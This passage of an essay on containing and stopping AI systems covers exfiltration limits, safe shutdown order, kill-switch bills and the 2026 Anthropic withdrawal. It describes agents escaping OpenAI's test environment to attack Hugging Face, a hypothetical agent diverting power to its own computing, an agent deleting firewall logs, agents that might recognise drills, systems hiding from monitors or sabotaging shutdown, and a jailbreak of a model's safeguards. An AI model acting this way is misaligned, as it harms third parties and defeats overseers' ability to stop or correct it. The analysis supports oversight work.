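Some computer scientists think containment can't work even in principle. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) bases its argument on the halting problem, which is the problem of telling whether a program will finish or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this for every program and every input.

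Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no method can always decide whether a superintelligence will do harm, because a superintelligence could run any program, and no checker can correctly determine for every program whether running it would harm people. If such a checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any program eventually finishes. We would take a program that does nothing outside its own computer and add a final instruction that does harm. The combined program would harm people exactly when the original program finishes, so checking it for harm would show whether the original finishes. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved can't be done in general.

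They add that, by Rice's theorem, the same holds for almost any question about what programs do. No general method can even decide whether a program is superintelligent.

The proof about the checker is sound, but it shows less than the paper's title claims. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if a control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. The grid company doesn't need a strategy that selective. Its load ceiling rejects every command above a certain number, including some that would have been harmless. Applying the ceiling only requires comparing two numbers, without predicting what the agent's program will do, so the halting problem doesn't prevent it. The crudest strategy, leaving the machine switched off, prevents all harm from it and fails their definition only because it also prevents everything useful.

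Even without a method that works for all programs, people can sometimes answer the question for a particular one. The paper uses the example of a "busy beaver", a very simple program that writes as many marks as possible before it stops. No general method can identify these record holders. In 2016 nobody knew whether the best five-state program yet found, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, held the record. In 2024 a group of mostly amateur mathematicians proved that it did. The theorem applies to all software, including the programs on a phone, and people manage the risks of those programs without a perfect checker.

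Alfonseca and colleagues recognise that engineers can prove some restricted programs safe, such as software that schedules trains. They reply that such restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence, which would need general abilities and information about the whole world to help with epidemics or poverty. This is a better argument than their theorem. The company can confine an agent that adjusts power lines far more tightly than one that plans a country's response to an epidemic, because it can set a maximum load for a line, but nobody can write an equivalent limit for advice. The argument is a reason to expect that containment will make a system much less useful, but it doesn't prove that a particular limit will fail.

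### Copies, open weights and human helpers

All these checks work only on machines that somebody can find. For the worst cases, Vermeer has explored "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down a rogue system and disrupt it. Hall calls this idea far more speculative than using existing security tools. Using such agents would also mean trusting a second powerful system to stop the first.

It is best to deal with a copy of a model before it leaves the company that runs it. A model is a large file, so the company can slow its transfer by limiting how fast data flows out of the building. A one-terabyte model would take a little over two hours to leave through a connection of one gigabit per second, but about 93 days if the company limited outgoing data to one megabit per second. This limit works whether or not the model cooperates, and it gives people three months to notice the transfer. It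 doesn't help with a much smaller model, or with an employee who carries the model out on a disk.

A copy that escapes still needs suitable chips, electricity and someone to pay for them. Cloud providers could make it harder for the copy to get chips by checking who their customers are. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) proposed making these providers legally liable for dangerous agents on their machines, but acknowledged that liability would help less if an AI system could easily evade their monitoring. It also proposed an international off-switch that could rapidly deactivate AI systems around the world.

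When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download the numbers that make it up, so it is too late to keep the model contained. Ansari notes that nobody can recall or repair such a model after its release. The developer can close its own service, but the copies on other people's computers will keep working. Stopping them by cutting power or cloud accounts would require action in every country where somebody has a copy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats the number of copies that would make an off-switch unworkable as an open question. The answer probably depends on the hardware a model needs, because a government might be able to watch a few hundred data centres but not every laptop.

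Training may also become harder to stop. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across several continents and connected by the ordinary internet. Such a project isn't run from a single account or building. These models are small compared with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and it isn't clear whether models trained this way can keep up with the largest ones.

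People can undo any of these checks for a system. Someone might open a new cloud account for it, renew its licence or plug a cable back in, either for money or because they believe it is right. They may not know whom they are working for. Turchin recommends that no single person should have the authority to release a system. In May 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. These rules protect against one bribed or deceived employee, but much less so if the company's directors depend on the system and want to keep it running. Turchin also concedes that most of his measures would work poorly against an AI system working with people, for example as a self-improving company.

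He collected more than 50 ideas for confining AI and concluded that together they might contain a system of roughly human ability, but not a superintelligence. Their main use would be to stop a confined system from improving itself into a superintelligence. He guesses that a system as capable as ten people working together could be operated safely under some of these measures, while one as capable as more than a thousand people would break most of them. He describes the figure of ten as intuitive and has no experiments to support either figure.

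Turchin also expects any containment to fail eventually, so he would use the most powerful systems as rarely as possible. If each question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, people have about a 90% chance of asking 1,000 questions safely. That might be acceptable for an oracle that people consult a few times a year about cancer research, but an agent that takes 5,000 actions a day would take its first 1,000 within five hours.

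Even for systems of about human ability, whether containment works depends on how well people build it. In 2026, agents that were not superintelligent got out of OpenAI's test environment.

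## How to stop a system without causing further harm

Switching off a machine also ends any protection it was providing, so a stop can work exactly as planned and still leave people worse off. Perez gives the example of a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil, which its engineer parked for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, on 5 July 2013. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters cut off its fuel and turned off its electrical breakers, as the railway instructed. The air gradually leaked out of the brakes, and just before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the middle of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

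Shutting a system down is safe only if nothing becomes dangerous when it stops. An airliner has to land before it can be safely shut down, so when US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 Max in 2019, they let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. Suppose a grid company's AI agent adjusts load limits every few minutes on a hot afternoon. If an operator shuts it down at three o'clock, the substations keep the limits set for that time, which may be dangerous by five, when demand has risen. It would be safer for the control software to load a fixed set of cautious limits automatically when the agent stops, with an engineer on duty to change them.

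For each job an AI agent does, the company has to work out beforehand how to stop it without causing further harm. There is little legal guidance on this, because none of the forty sets of AI rules that Perez surveyed specifies the order in which to carry out the steps of a stop.

### Escalators, chemical plants, railways and agents

The escalator's stop is the simplest of the four kinds that Perez compares. Anyone can see that a rider has fallen and is allowed to press the red button. But in February 2026, at a station near Boston, riders passed a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two cases can't prove that the campaign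 made the difference, but they show that a working button doesn't help if nobody thinks to press it.

Operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a particular order, because it may hold material that is hot, under pressure or halfway through a reaction. Cutting the power can cause the explosion or leak that they wanted to prevent. They might, for example, stop feeding in raw material but keep the cooling running until the reaction dies down.

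If a plant's operators don't respond to an alarm, a separate automatic system takes over. Its sensors measure a quantity such as pressure, its logic compares the reading with a fixed threshold, and its valves bring the plant to a safe state if the reading crosses that threshold. Engineers commonly design these valves to move to their safe position when they lose power or their control signal, as happens when a cable is cut. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection if this system fails.

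The shutdown system runs on software, so attackers can target it too. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown. The fail-safe design worked only by luck, since a more careful attacker might have disabled the controllers without triggering a shutdown. The grid company should assume that a capable agent would be more careful, and keep at least one protection that no software can change.

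Operators can also misread alarms. In 2014, staff at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, thought a familiar problem with condensed water was causing rising pressure. The cause was a toxic chemical, which leaked and killed four workers.

Stopping a train endangers the train behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a stopped train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. A driver who set one off had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. According to an opinion article in Gulf News, OpenAI has adopted a rule with the same logic, under which staff should pause an activity after the most severe monitoring alerts unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule protects against a failure to respond but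 not against a wrong decision, such as the one OpenAI's staff made when they let the test continue on 27 June.

Railways also show why people affected by a stop need to know what is happening. On modern trains, pulling the passenger alarm between stations alerts the driver but doesn't apply the brakes, because a tunnel is a bad place for a train to stop. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm, which worked as designed, but they saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

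Stopping an AI agent can involve all of these difficulties at once. Its work is spread over many systems, the order of the steps matters, and other companies may be waiting for its next message. Unlike a train or a chemical reaction, the agent might also try to prevent the stop.

### Halting an agent that makes payments

Suppose the grid company has a second agent, which pays its suppliers. At ten on a Tuesday morning, a clerk notices that it has sent a contractor's money to an unfamiliar bank account, and the finance director cancels the agent's access. The agent can do nothing more, but it leaves the day's work in four different conditions:

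| Condition at 10:00 | Payments | What happens if staff do nothing more | What staff should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 240 | The money stays where it went | Find the wrong ones and ask for the money back |
| Sent to the bank but pending | 60 | The bank pays them before noon | Ask the bank to hold all 60, then release the correct ones |
| Scheduled for Friday | 100 | The bank pays them on Friday | Cancel the wrong ones and confirm the rest |
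| Invoices not yet handled | 35 | Nobody pays them | Give them to a clerk, the most urgent first |

The director's screen would show an idle agent while the bank still held 160 of the agent's instructions. Gulf News, discussing a similar case, warns that a problem can look resolved on a dashboard that shows no activity while connected services are still processing earlier orders.

Staff should deal with the 60 pending payments first, because they will soon be unable to stop them. The scheduled payments can wait until Wednesday. Cancelling all the payments would be simpler, but a small contractor that isn't paid on Friday may be unable to pay its workers.

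The company should copy each record before anyone corrects it, because a correction can erase evidence of how the error arose. It needs the invoices the agent read, the agent's instructions and messages, the bank's records, and a note of which version of the model was running. These will show whether the agent made a mistake or followed an instruction that a fraudster had hidden in an invoice. If it was fraud, every other agent that reads invoices is also at risk. Perez points out that cutting the power may corrupt the logs, which could destroy some of this evidence.

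An agent can also destroy evidence before it is stopped. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from allied countries, describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs.

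Reversing payments carries its own risk. If staff pay 20 urgent bills by hand and the bank then releases the agent's pending payments for the same bills, the company pays twice. If every invoice has a unique reference number, the accounting software can refuse the second payment. Some effects cannot be reversed. For example, if a supplier has received an email saying that its money is on the way, staff have to write to the supplier again.

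### When people can't do without the system

The more work an organisation gives to an AI system, the more disruptive it is to stop the system, and the more reluctant managers will be to order a stop. A clerk can take over if the system was handling 35 invoices, but probably not if it was handling 35,000.

Perez imagines a country that gets most of its drinking water from desalination plants. An AI agent that allocates the country's electricity diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the plants. The authorities halt the agent, but the plants take days to recover and people have no other source of water. In early September 2026, a bloom of bacteria in the sea shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. This shows that plants a country relies on can fail together even without AI, though it doesn't make a power-diverting agent any more likely.

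If an agent is running a water supply without problems when a warning sign appears, the decision to stop it is harder because the stop itself could cut off the water. Suppose that a real warning means a $1 billion loss that a one-day stop would prevent. While staff can still do the work by hand, the stop costs $1 million, so it is worth ordering if the chance that the warning is real is above 0.1%. Ten years later, managers have made the mistake of letting the manual procedure lapse, and nobody remembers it. The same stop now costs $50 million and is worth ordering only if the chance is above 5%. Managers will therefore rightly ignore many warnings that would once have justified a stop, even though the danger hasn't changed.

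Stopping a system could also cut off many organisations at once. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, says smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few leading models. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that when essential institutions share models, their failures may become correlated. Likewise, if a hospital, a bank and the grid company all rent one model, shutting it down affects all three. The hospital may have a contract with a backup supplier but learn only during the shutdown that the backup runs on the same model.

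### Fallbacks and drills

An organisation can limit the harm from stopping an AI system by keeping a way to work without AI. The grid company needs its fixed limits, printed procedures and enough engineers who can run the network themselves. This is expensive because the company must pay people to retain skills they seldom use, and a competitor that doesn't pay for this will look more efficient until something goes wrong. But the fallback still works if every AI system has the same fault.

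Returning to an earlier version of the model is less disruptive. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend keeping the means to go back to "known-good agent behaviours". This helps when an update introduced the fault, but much less if the older version has the fault too or the problem lies in the agent's passwords or data. In July OpenAI had to shut down a whole family of related models, not only the one mainly responsible. A company that rents its model also can't go back to a version its supplier has withdrawn.

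Sometimes a partial stop is enough. The agencies call this "graceful degradation", meaning that a system keeps some functions when others fail. The grid agent might lose the ability to change settings but keep reading meters and reporting faults. US regulators did something similar in 2023 when they recalled about two million Teslas over a driver-assistance feature. The cars stayed on the road and received a software update that added alerts and restrictions. A partial stop suits a known fault in one function, but not an agent whose goals are in doubt, since its reports might also mislead people.

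Operators shouldn't rely on any of these fallbacks until they have tested it. In a drill, the grid company might halt its agent at one substation on a quiet Sunday, time the halt, check for tasks still running, and have engineers operate the substation until evening. Later drills could cover more substations, on working days and without notice. A successful drill is good evidence that the staff, passwords and printed procedures are ready, but the agent may recognise a drill, so its compliance is only weak evidence that it would accept a real stop.

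The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to develop and test procedures for containing a compromised agent and recovering afterwards. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight other bodies. This guidance on AI in industrial control ends by stressing human approval and failsafes, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*.

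There is little evidence that organisations follow such advice, and what exists looks discouraging. ITPro reports that Kiteworks, which sells data-security products, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The company benefits from alarming figures, but even if this one is greatly exaggerated, many organisations would still be unprepared. The remaining 21% may have tested only the shutdown itself, which is much easier than running a business for a week without the agent.

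### What to show before a restart

Aviation is much stricter about restarting than AI companies are. After grounding the 737 Max in March 2019, the US regulator kept it out of service for about twenty months. Boeing had to change the software, pilots needed new training, and the regulator had to certify the aircraft again. Each aircraft then had to receive the required corrections before it could fly. When the regulator grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents, it required operators to modify the battery system before resuming flights. It set no return date for either aircraft. Operators had to show that they had removed the risk, but they didn't have to wait for the accident investigation to finish.

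OpenAI fell well short of this in July because it resumed testing two days after taking the damaged service offline. Anthropic came closer by restoring its withdrawn models in stages, after a fix for the weakness the government had pointed to.

Before the payments agent resumes work, the grid company should be able to explain every payment in the table and every account the agent used or created. It should also be able to reproduce the error in a copy of the system and show that the repaired version no longer makes it. Someone outside the repair team should check both results. The company should also test again that it can stop the agent, because the repair may have changed how the stop works and staff may need it within the hour.

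Operators can then restart the agent with fewer permissions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in phases, and taking them away after failures. The payments agent might first prepare payments for a clerk to send, then send small ones itself to suppliers it has paid before.

Each phase has to last long enough to reveal the fault if it is still there. Suppose the agent used to misdirect one payment in 10,000. If the repair did nothing, there would be only about a 5% chance that the next 30,000 payments were all correct, so the phase should cover at least that many. At 500 payments a day, that would take sixty days. This reasoning works for an accidental fault that occurs at a steady rate. An agent that misdirected money to pursue its own goal could wait until people stopped checking, so the company would never have good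 grounds to let it send money unchecked again.

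## Who may order a stop, and on what evidence

A grid company's finance director can cut off her payments agent without asking anyone. It is less clear who could make the company's supplier switch off the underlying model, which hospitals and banks may also be using. Perez argues that any law on stopping AI has to settle what people are able to stop, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts.

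All four questions are easy to answer for an escalator, since anyone can recognise a trapped rider and may press the button. They are much harder for the grid agent. The company can cancel the agent's accounts, but only the supplier can withdraw the model. If the company's engineers think the agent is misbehaving and the supplier's staff think it is working normally, someone must have the authority to make the final decision.

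### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 shows what can happen when the law doesn't settle who may order a stop or on what evidence. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had given Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. Three days later, a government directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

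Because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, an order about some users became a withdrawal from everyone.

The government's authority was less clear. The Commerce Department issued the directive as an export control, which restricts what foreigners can obtain. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this an escalation in the use of such controls on AI. The government has not published the directive, and Perez could not identify its exact legal basis. An executive order on AI from earlier that month did not provide one, since it expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, but it did so under protest and only because of a voluntary agreement.

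The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

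Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that applying this standard to every company would essentially end the release of new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot to lose from the order, and the government may have had reasons it couldn't publish. There is also a good case for stopping first and investigating later when the danger could be severe. The US aviation regulator grounded the 737 Max on preliminary evidence, but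 it published its order, so Boeing and the airlines could see the grounds and dispute them. When Fable 5 was ordered withdrawn in June 2026, outsiders had only Anthropic's account of the grounds.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). It removed the remaining controls on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models.

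Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating such bypasses. Ratings would depend on how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic points out that governments currently have no agreed standard for when to act. Settling on a scale in advance would help, but the scale would be more credible if the companies it applies to did not write it.

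### What stopped harmful systems in the past

Perez's study of AI incidents also gives some idea of who stops harmful systems in practice. The system was stopped in only 241 of the 1,213 incidents he kept. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system, which is what most people imagine a kill switch to be, was used in the other 32.

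In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day after it began producing racist messages. In 2022, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

Perez also asked what had prevented a stop in the other 972 cases. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the remaining 632, a stop was conceivable, but either nobody had the legal authority to require it or nobody had built the technical means:

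| Kind of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Share that were legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

One of the legal cases is COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution was responsible for suspending it. In one of the technical cases, a security robot ran over a small child in a shopping mall because no system yet existed that could have recognised the danger and stopped the robot in time.

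Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents. They agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez resolved the disagreements by rules he had set in advance, and decided the hardest cases himself. When he rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five. He had chosen difficult cases, so the overall error rate is probably lower, but two models can clearly make the same mistake.

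The legal share also depends on how one classifies deepfakes and other fabricated media. Perez counted these as legal gaps because the main things missing were a duty to remove them and a remedy that works across borders. He accepts that someone who stresses how hard it is to screen such material reliably would call many of them technical.

The study is good evidence that many harmful systems have kept running because nobody had the authority to stop them, but it provides little evidence about what will be missing when the system is a capable AI agent. Among the most autonomous systems, the missing element was technical in 30 cases and legal in five. Only six of those 30 were software agents like the grid company's, while 15 were vehicles and eight were robots.

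### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the US government order a stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. It covers an AI system if its development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices and the company offers the system to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Systems that a company provides only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

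Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, among others, after deciding that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
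- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions without permission or gaining access to its own weights.

The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order must be proportionate. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability or moving its users to an older version. The company carries out the order itself. Homeland Security would get no direct access to the company's servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

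The company must then preserve the model and its records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Officials verify its compliance. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking doesn't suspend the order. The Secretary has five days to answer, and if no answer comes, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

A company that ignores an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For the smallest company covered, that is almost 15 times its daily revenue from the system. A company earning $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day, so paying the fine might cost it less than complying. The Secretary could then ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

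The list of incidents sensibly includes warning signs, such as a system hiding from its monitors, as well as disasters. But an official can't order a stop until an incident has occurred, even with good reason to expect one. The bill also doesn't define a shutdown or specify what a company must show before it restarts a system. And if a court applied the revenue test to each model separately, the law wouldn't cover a new model until after the end of a calendar year in which it had earned $500 million.

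PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, listed 11 cosponsors by 5 October and no recorded votes.

### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face attack?

The draft of the bill on Congressman Ted Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and the draft fits the attack badly. News reports still presented the bill as a response to the attack. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Lieu as wanting the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models".

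All four kinds of incident exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. There is a good argument that the attack still counts, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. Hugging Face's servers were not part of any test. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that everything the agents did was part of a test that went wrong. Congress could settle this by adding that the exclusion ends when a system affects anyone outside the test.

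A second dispute would be over the model, because the bill covers companies based on the technology they offer to others. OpenAI would be covered because of its public products, but it is unclear whether the government could then order it to stop an unreleased research model.

Even if the bill had clearly applied, it would probably not have prevented the attack. The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If OpenAI had treated the 27 June alert as an incident, its report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the attack began. But its staff thought the alert needed no action, so they would have had nothing to report. The bill might have helped later by giving officials a way to verify that every related model was off, which took OpenAI nine days after it halted its tests.

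### Other laws and bills

Louisiana senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but would let the company decide whether to use it. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy tried to pass it by unanimous consent on 16 September and that Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could mean further delay. Paul's worry is a better reason to limit such a law to the most powerful systems, as Lieu's bill does, than to have no law at all.

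Few laws deal with stopping AI. Of the forty sets of rules Perez surveyed, seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system that is already running.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk systems so that a person can interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar. Under Article 26, a company using such a system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. Public authorities can order a dangerous system off the market, but they have no power over the stop button. The Commission can also order the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December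 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

South Korea has almost the opposite arrangement. Since 2020, the head of any central government agency has been able to order a company to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and the company must comply unless it has a good reason not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company that receives an order might not have one. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole government with no office to run it. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

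| Rule | Who decides on a stop | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, US | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | A bill, with no recorded vote by 5 October |
| AI Emergency Button Act, US | The developer | If the system becomes uncontrollable | A bill, blocked from fast passage on 16 September |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, EU | The company using the system | When it has reason to see a danger | Law, but these duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028 |
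| Article 60 of the informatization act, South Korea | The head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | In force |
| AI law, Article 12, Vietnam | Developers, providers or state agencies | After a serious incident | In force since March 2026 |

The two American bills will lapse on 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, unless they become law first.

American states have come close to creating a power to stop an AI system. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model and every copy under their control, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it. California's later law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if the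 deception greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, but neither law lets anyone order the developer to switch the model off.

### What developers have promised

The leading developers have promised to hold back dangerous models, but Perez found nothing in their main safety policies about halting one that is already running. Anthropic's policy describes three scenarios that differ in what its competitors are doing, and in two of them it commits the company to delay development and deployment "as needed". Google DeepMind would withhold a model whose remaining risks it finds unacceptable. If a model reached OpenAI's highest risk level, the company would "halt further development" of it until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

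These promises leave the companies a lot of discretion. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached that level for cyber attacks. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it. Continuing may have been reasonable, since OpenAI needed to study the model to find out how dangerous it was. But it also shows that a company's promise to "halt" may not mean what outsiders expect.

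The voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 recommends internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, but it doesn't mention stopping a system.

### Who should hold the power

The best argument for leaving the decision with developers is that they know their systems and can act within minutes. They also made more of the stops in Perez's data than anyone else. But a developer loses money when it stops a popular model and may be the last to admit that its own work is dangerous. OpenAI's staff had all the access they needed on 27 June but let the test continue.

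A government can force a reluctant company to act, and can order several companies to stop at once. It also answers to voters for harm to people who never bought the product. But officials usually know less about the system than the company does, and may have political reasons to act. The June order shows why companies fear such a power when no law defines it. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes another bill, which would ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of AI. Such a department could build expertise, but it would still be part of the administration in office.

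Courts are more independent and hear both sides, but they are slow. Perez points out that even when judges act quickly, investigators first have to detect the threat, work out how to stop it and apply for an order. The grid agent could change all forty substations long before investigators reached a judge.

An independent body might have expertise while being separate from both the company and the government. The outside evaluators that Amodei proposed embedding in AI companies could become such a body. At present they would depend on the company for access, so Perez wants the law to guarantee independent evaluators and regulators the evidence they need. Evaluators may also come to share a company's outlook after working beside its staff for years, and people would still have to decide who appoints them. Perez would also give the government an emergency power over the infrastructure that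 AI systems run on, because a developer may be unable to stop its own system.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it is still "dangerously unclear" who would use AI shutdown switches, what they would shut off and when. The choice would be easier if lawmakers divided the authority to order a stop. A company can stop a system within minutes, an official can overrule a refusal within hours, and a judge can decide within days whether the stop should continue. Evaluators can give all three the same evidence.

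If a company insists that its system is safe and an official disagrees, Lieu's bill keeps the stop in place while the Secretary reconsiders. That is the right default if the possible harm is irreversible, since a company can recover from losing a week of sales. It is much less attractive when hospitals depend on the system, because stopping it may also cause irreversible harm.

### Abuse and theft of the switch

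An official could use the power to order a stop to punish a company that has criticised the government, or to silence a popular AI system shortly before an election. Under Lieu's bill, a single Secretary makes the decision. Requiring the other two officials to agree would add little protection, because the president can dismiss all three. Requiring a second signature from outside the administration, such as a judge's, would help more.

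A time limit would also help, because the bill gives orders no expiry date and a company might wait a week for the Secretary's answer and much longer for a court's. If every order lapsed after 72 hours unless a judge extended it, officials could still act quickly in an emergency but would soon have to justify the order. The bill requires a report to Congress on each order. It also exempts information companies submit from public-records laws, which protects their secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether an order was justified.

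Somebody might also steal or forge the authority to stop a system. Perez describes an agent that deleted its files, handed over its administrator rights and shut itself down because a stranger changed his display name to match its owner's. An attacker who could do the same to the grid agent wouldn't need to break into a substation. Keeping government officials away from the company's servers removes one route, but the company still has to verify that an order is real.

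Requiring two people to authorise a stop makes theft harder, but it also makes a real stop easier to miss. Suppose each authorised official has a 1% chance of having their credentials stolen in a given year, and can't be reached 5% of the time:

| Who must authorise a stop | Chance in a year that a thief could order one | Chance that nobody can order one when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
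| Both of two officials | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 |
| Any two of five officials | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 33,000 |

Letting any two of five officials authorise a stop, rather than relying on one official, makes it much less likely that stolen credentials will trigger a stop or that absences will prevent one. This assumes that each official's risk of theft or absence is independent of the others'. If all five use the same email system, one break-in could expose them all.

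### False alarms and false confidence

A less disruptive stop needs less evidence to justify it, so a law that offers milder steps as well as a complete shutdown lets officials act on weaker evidence. Milder steps also do less damage when officials are wrong. One might have worked in June. Anthropic eventually dealt with the reported bypass by blocking a particular kind of request, and the government could have asked for that first if it thought there was time.

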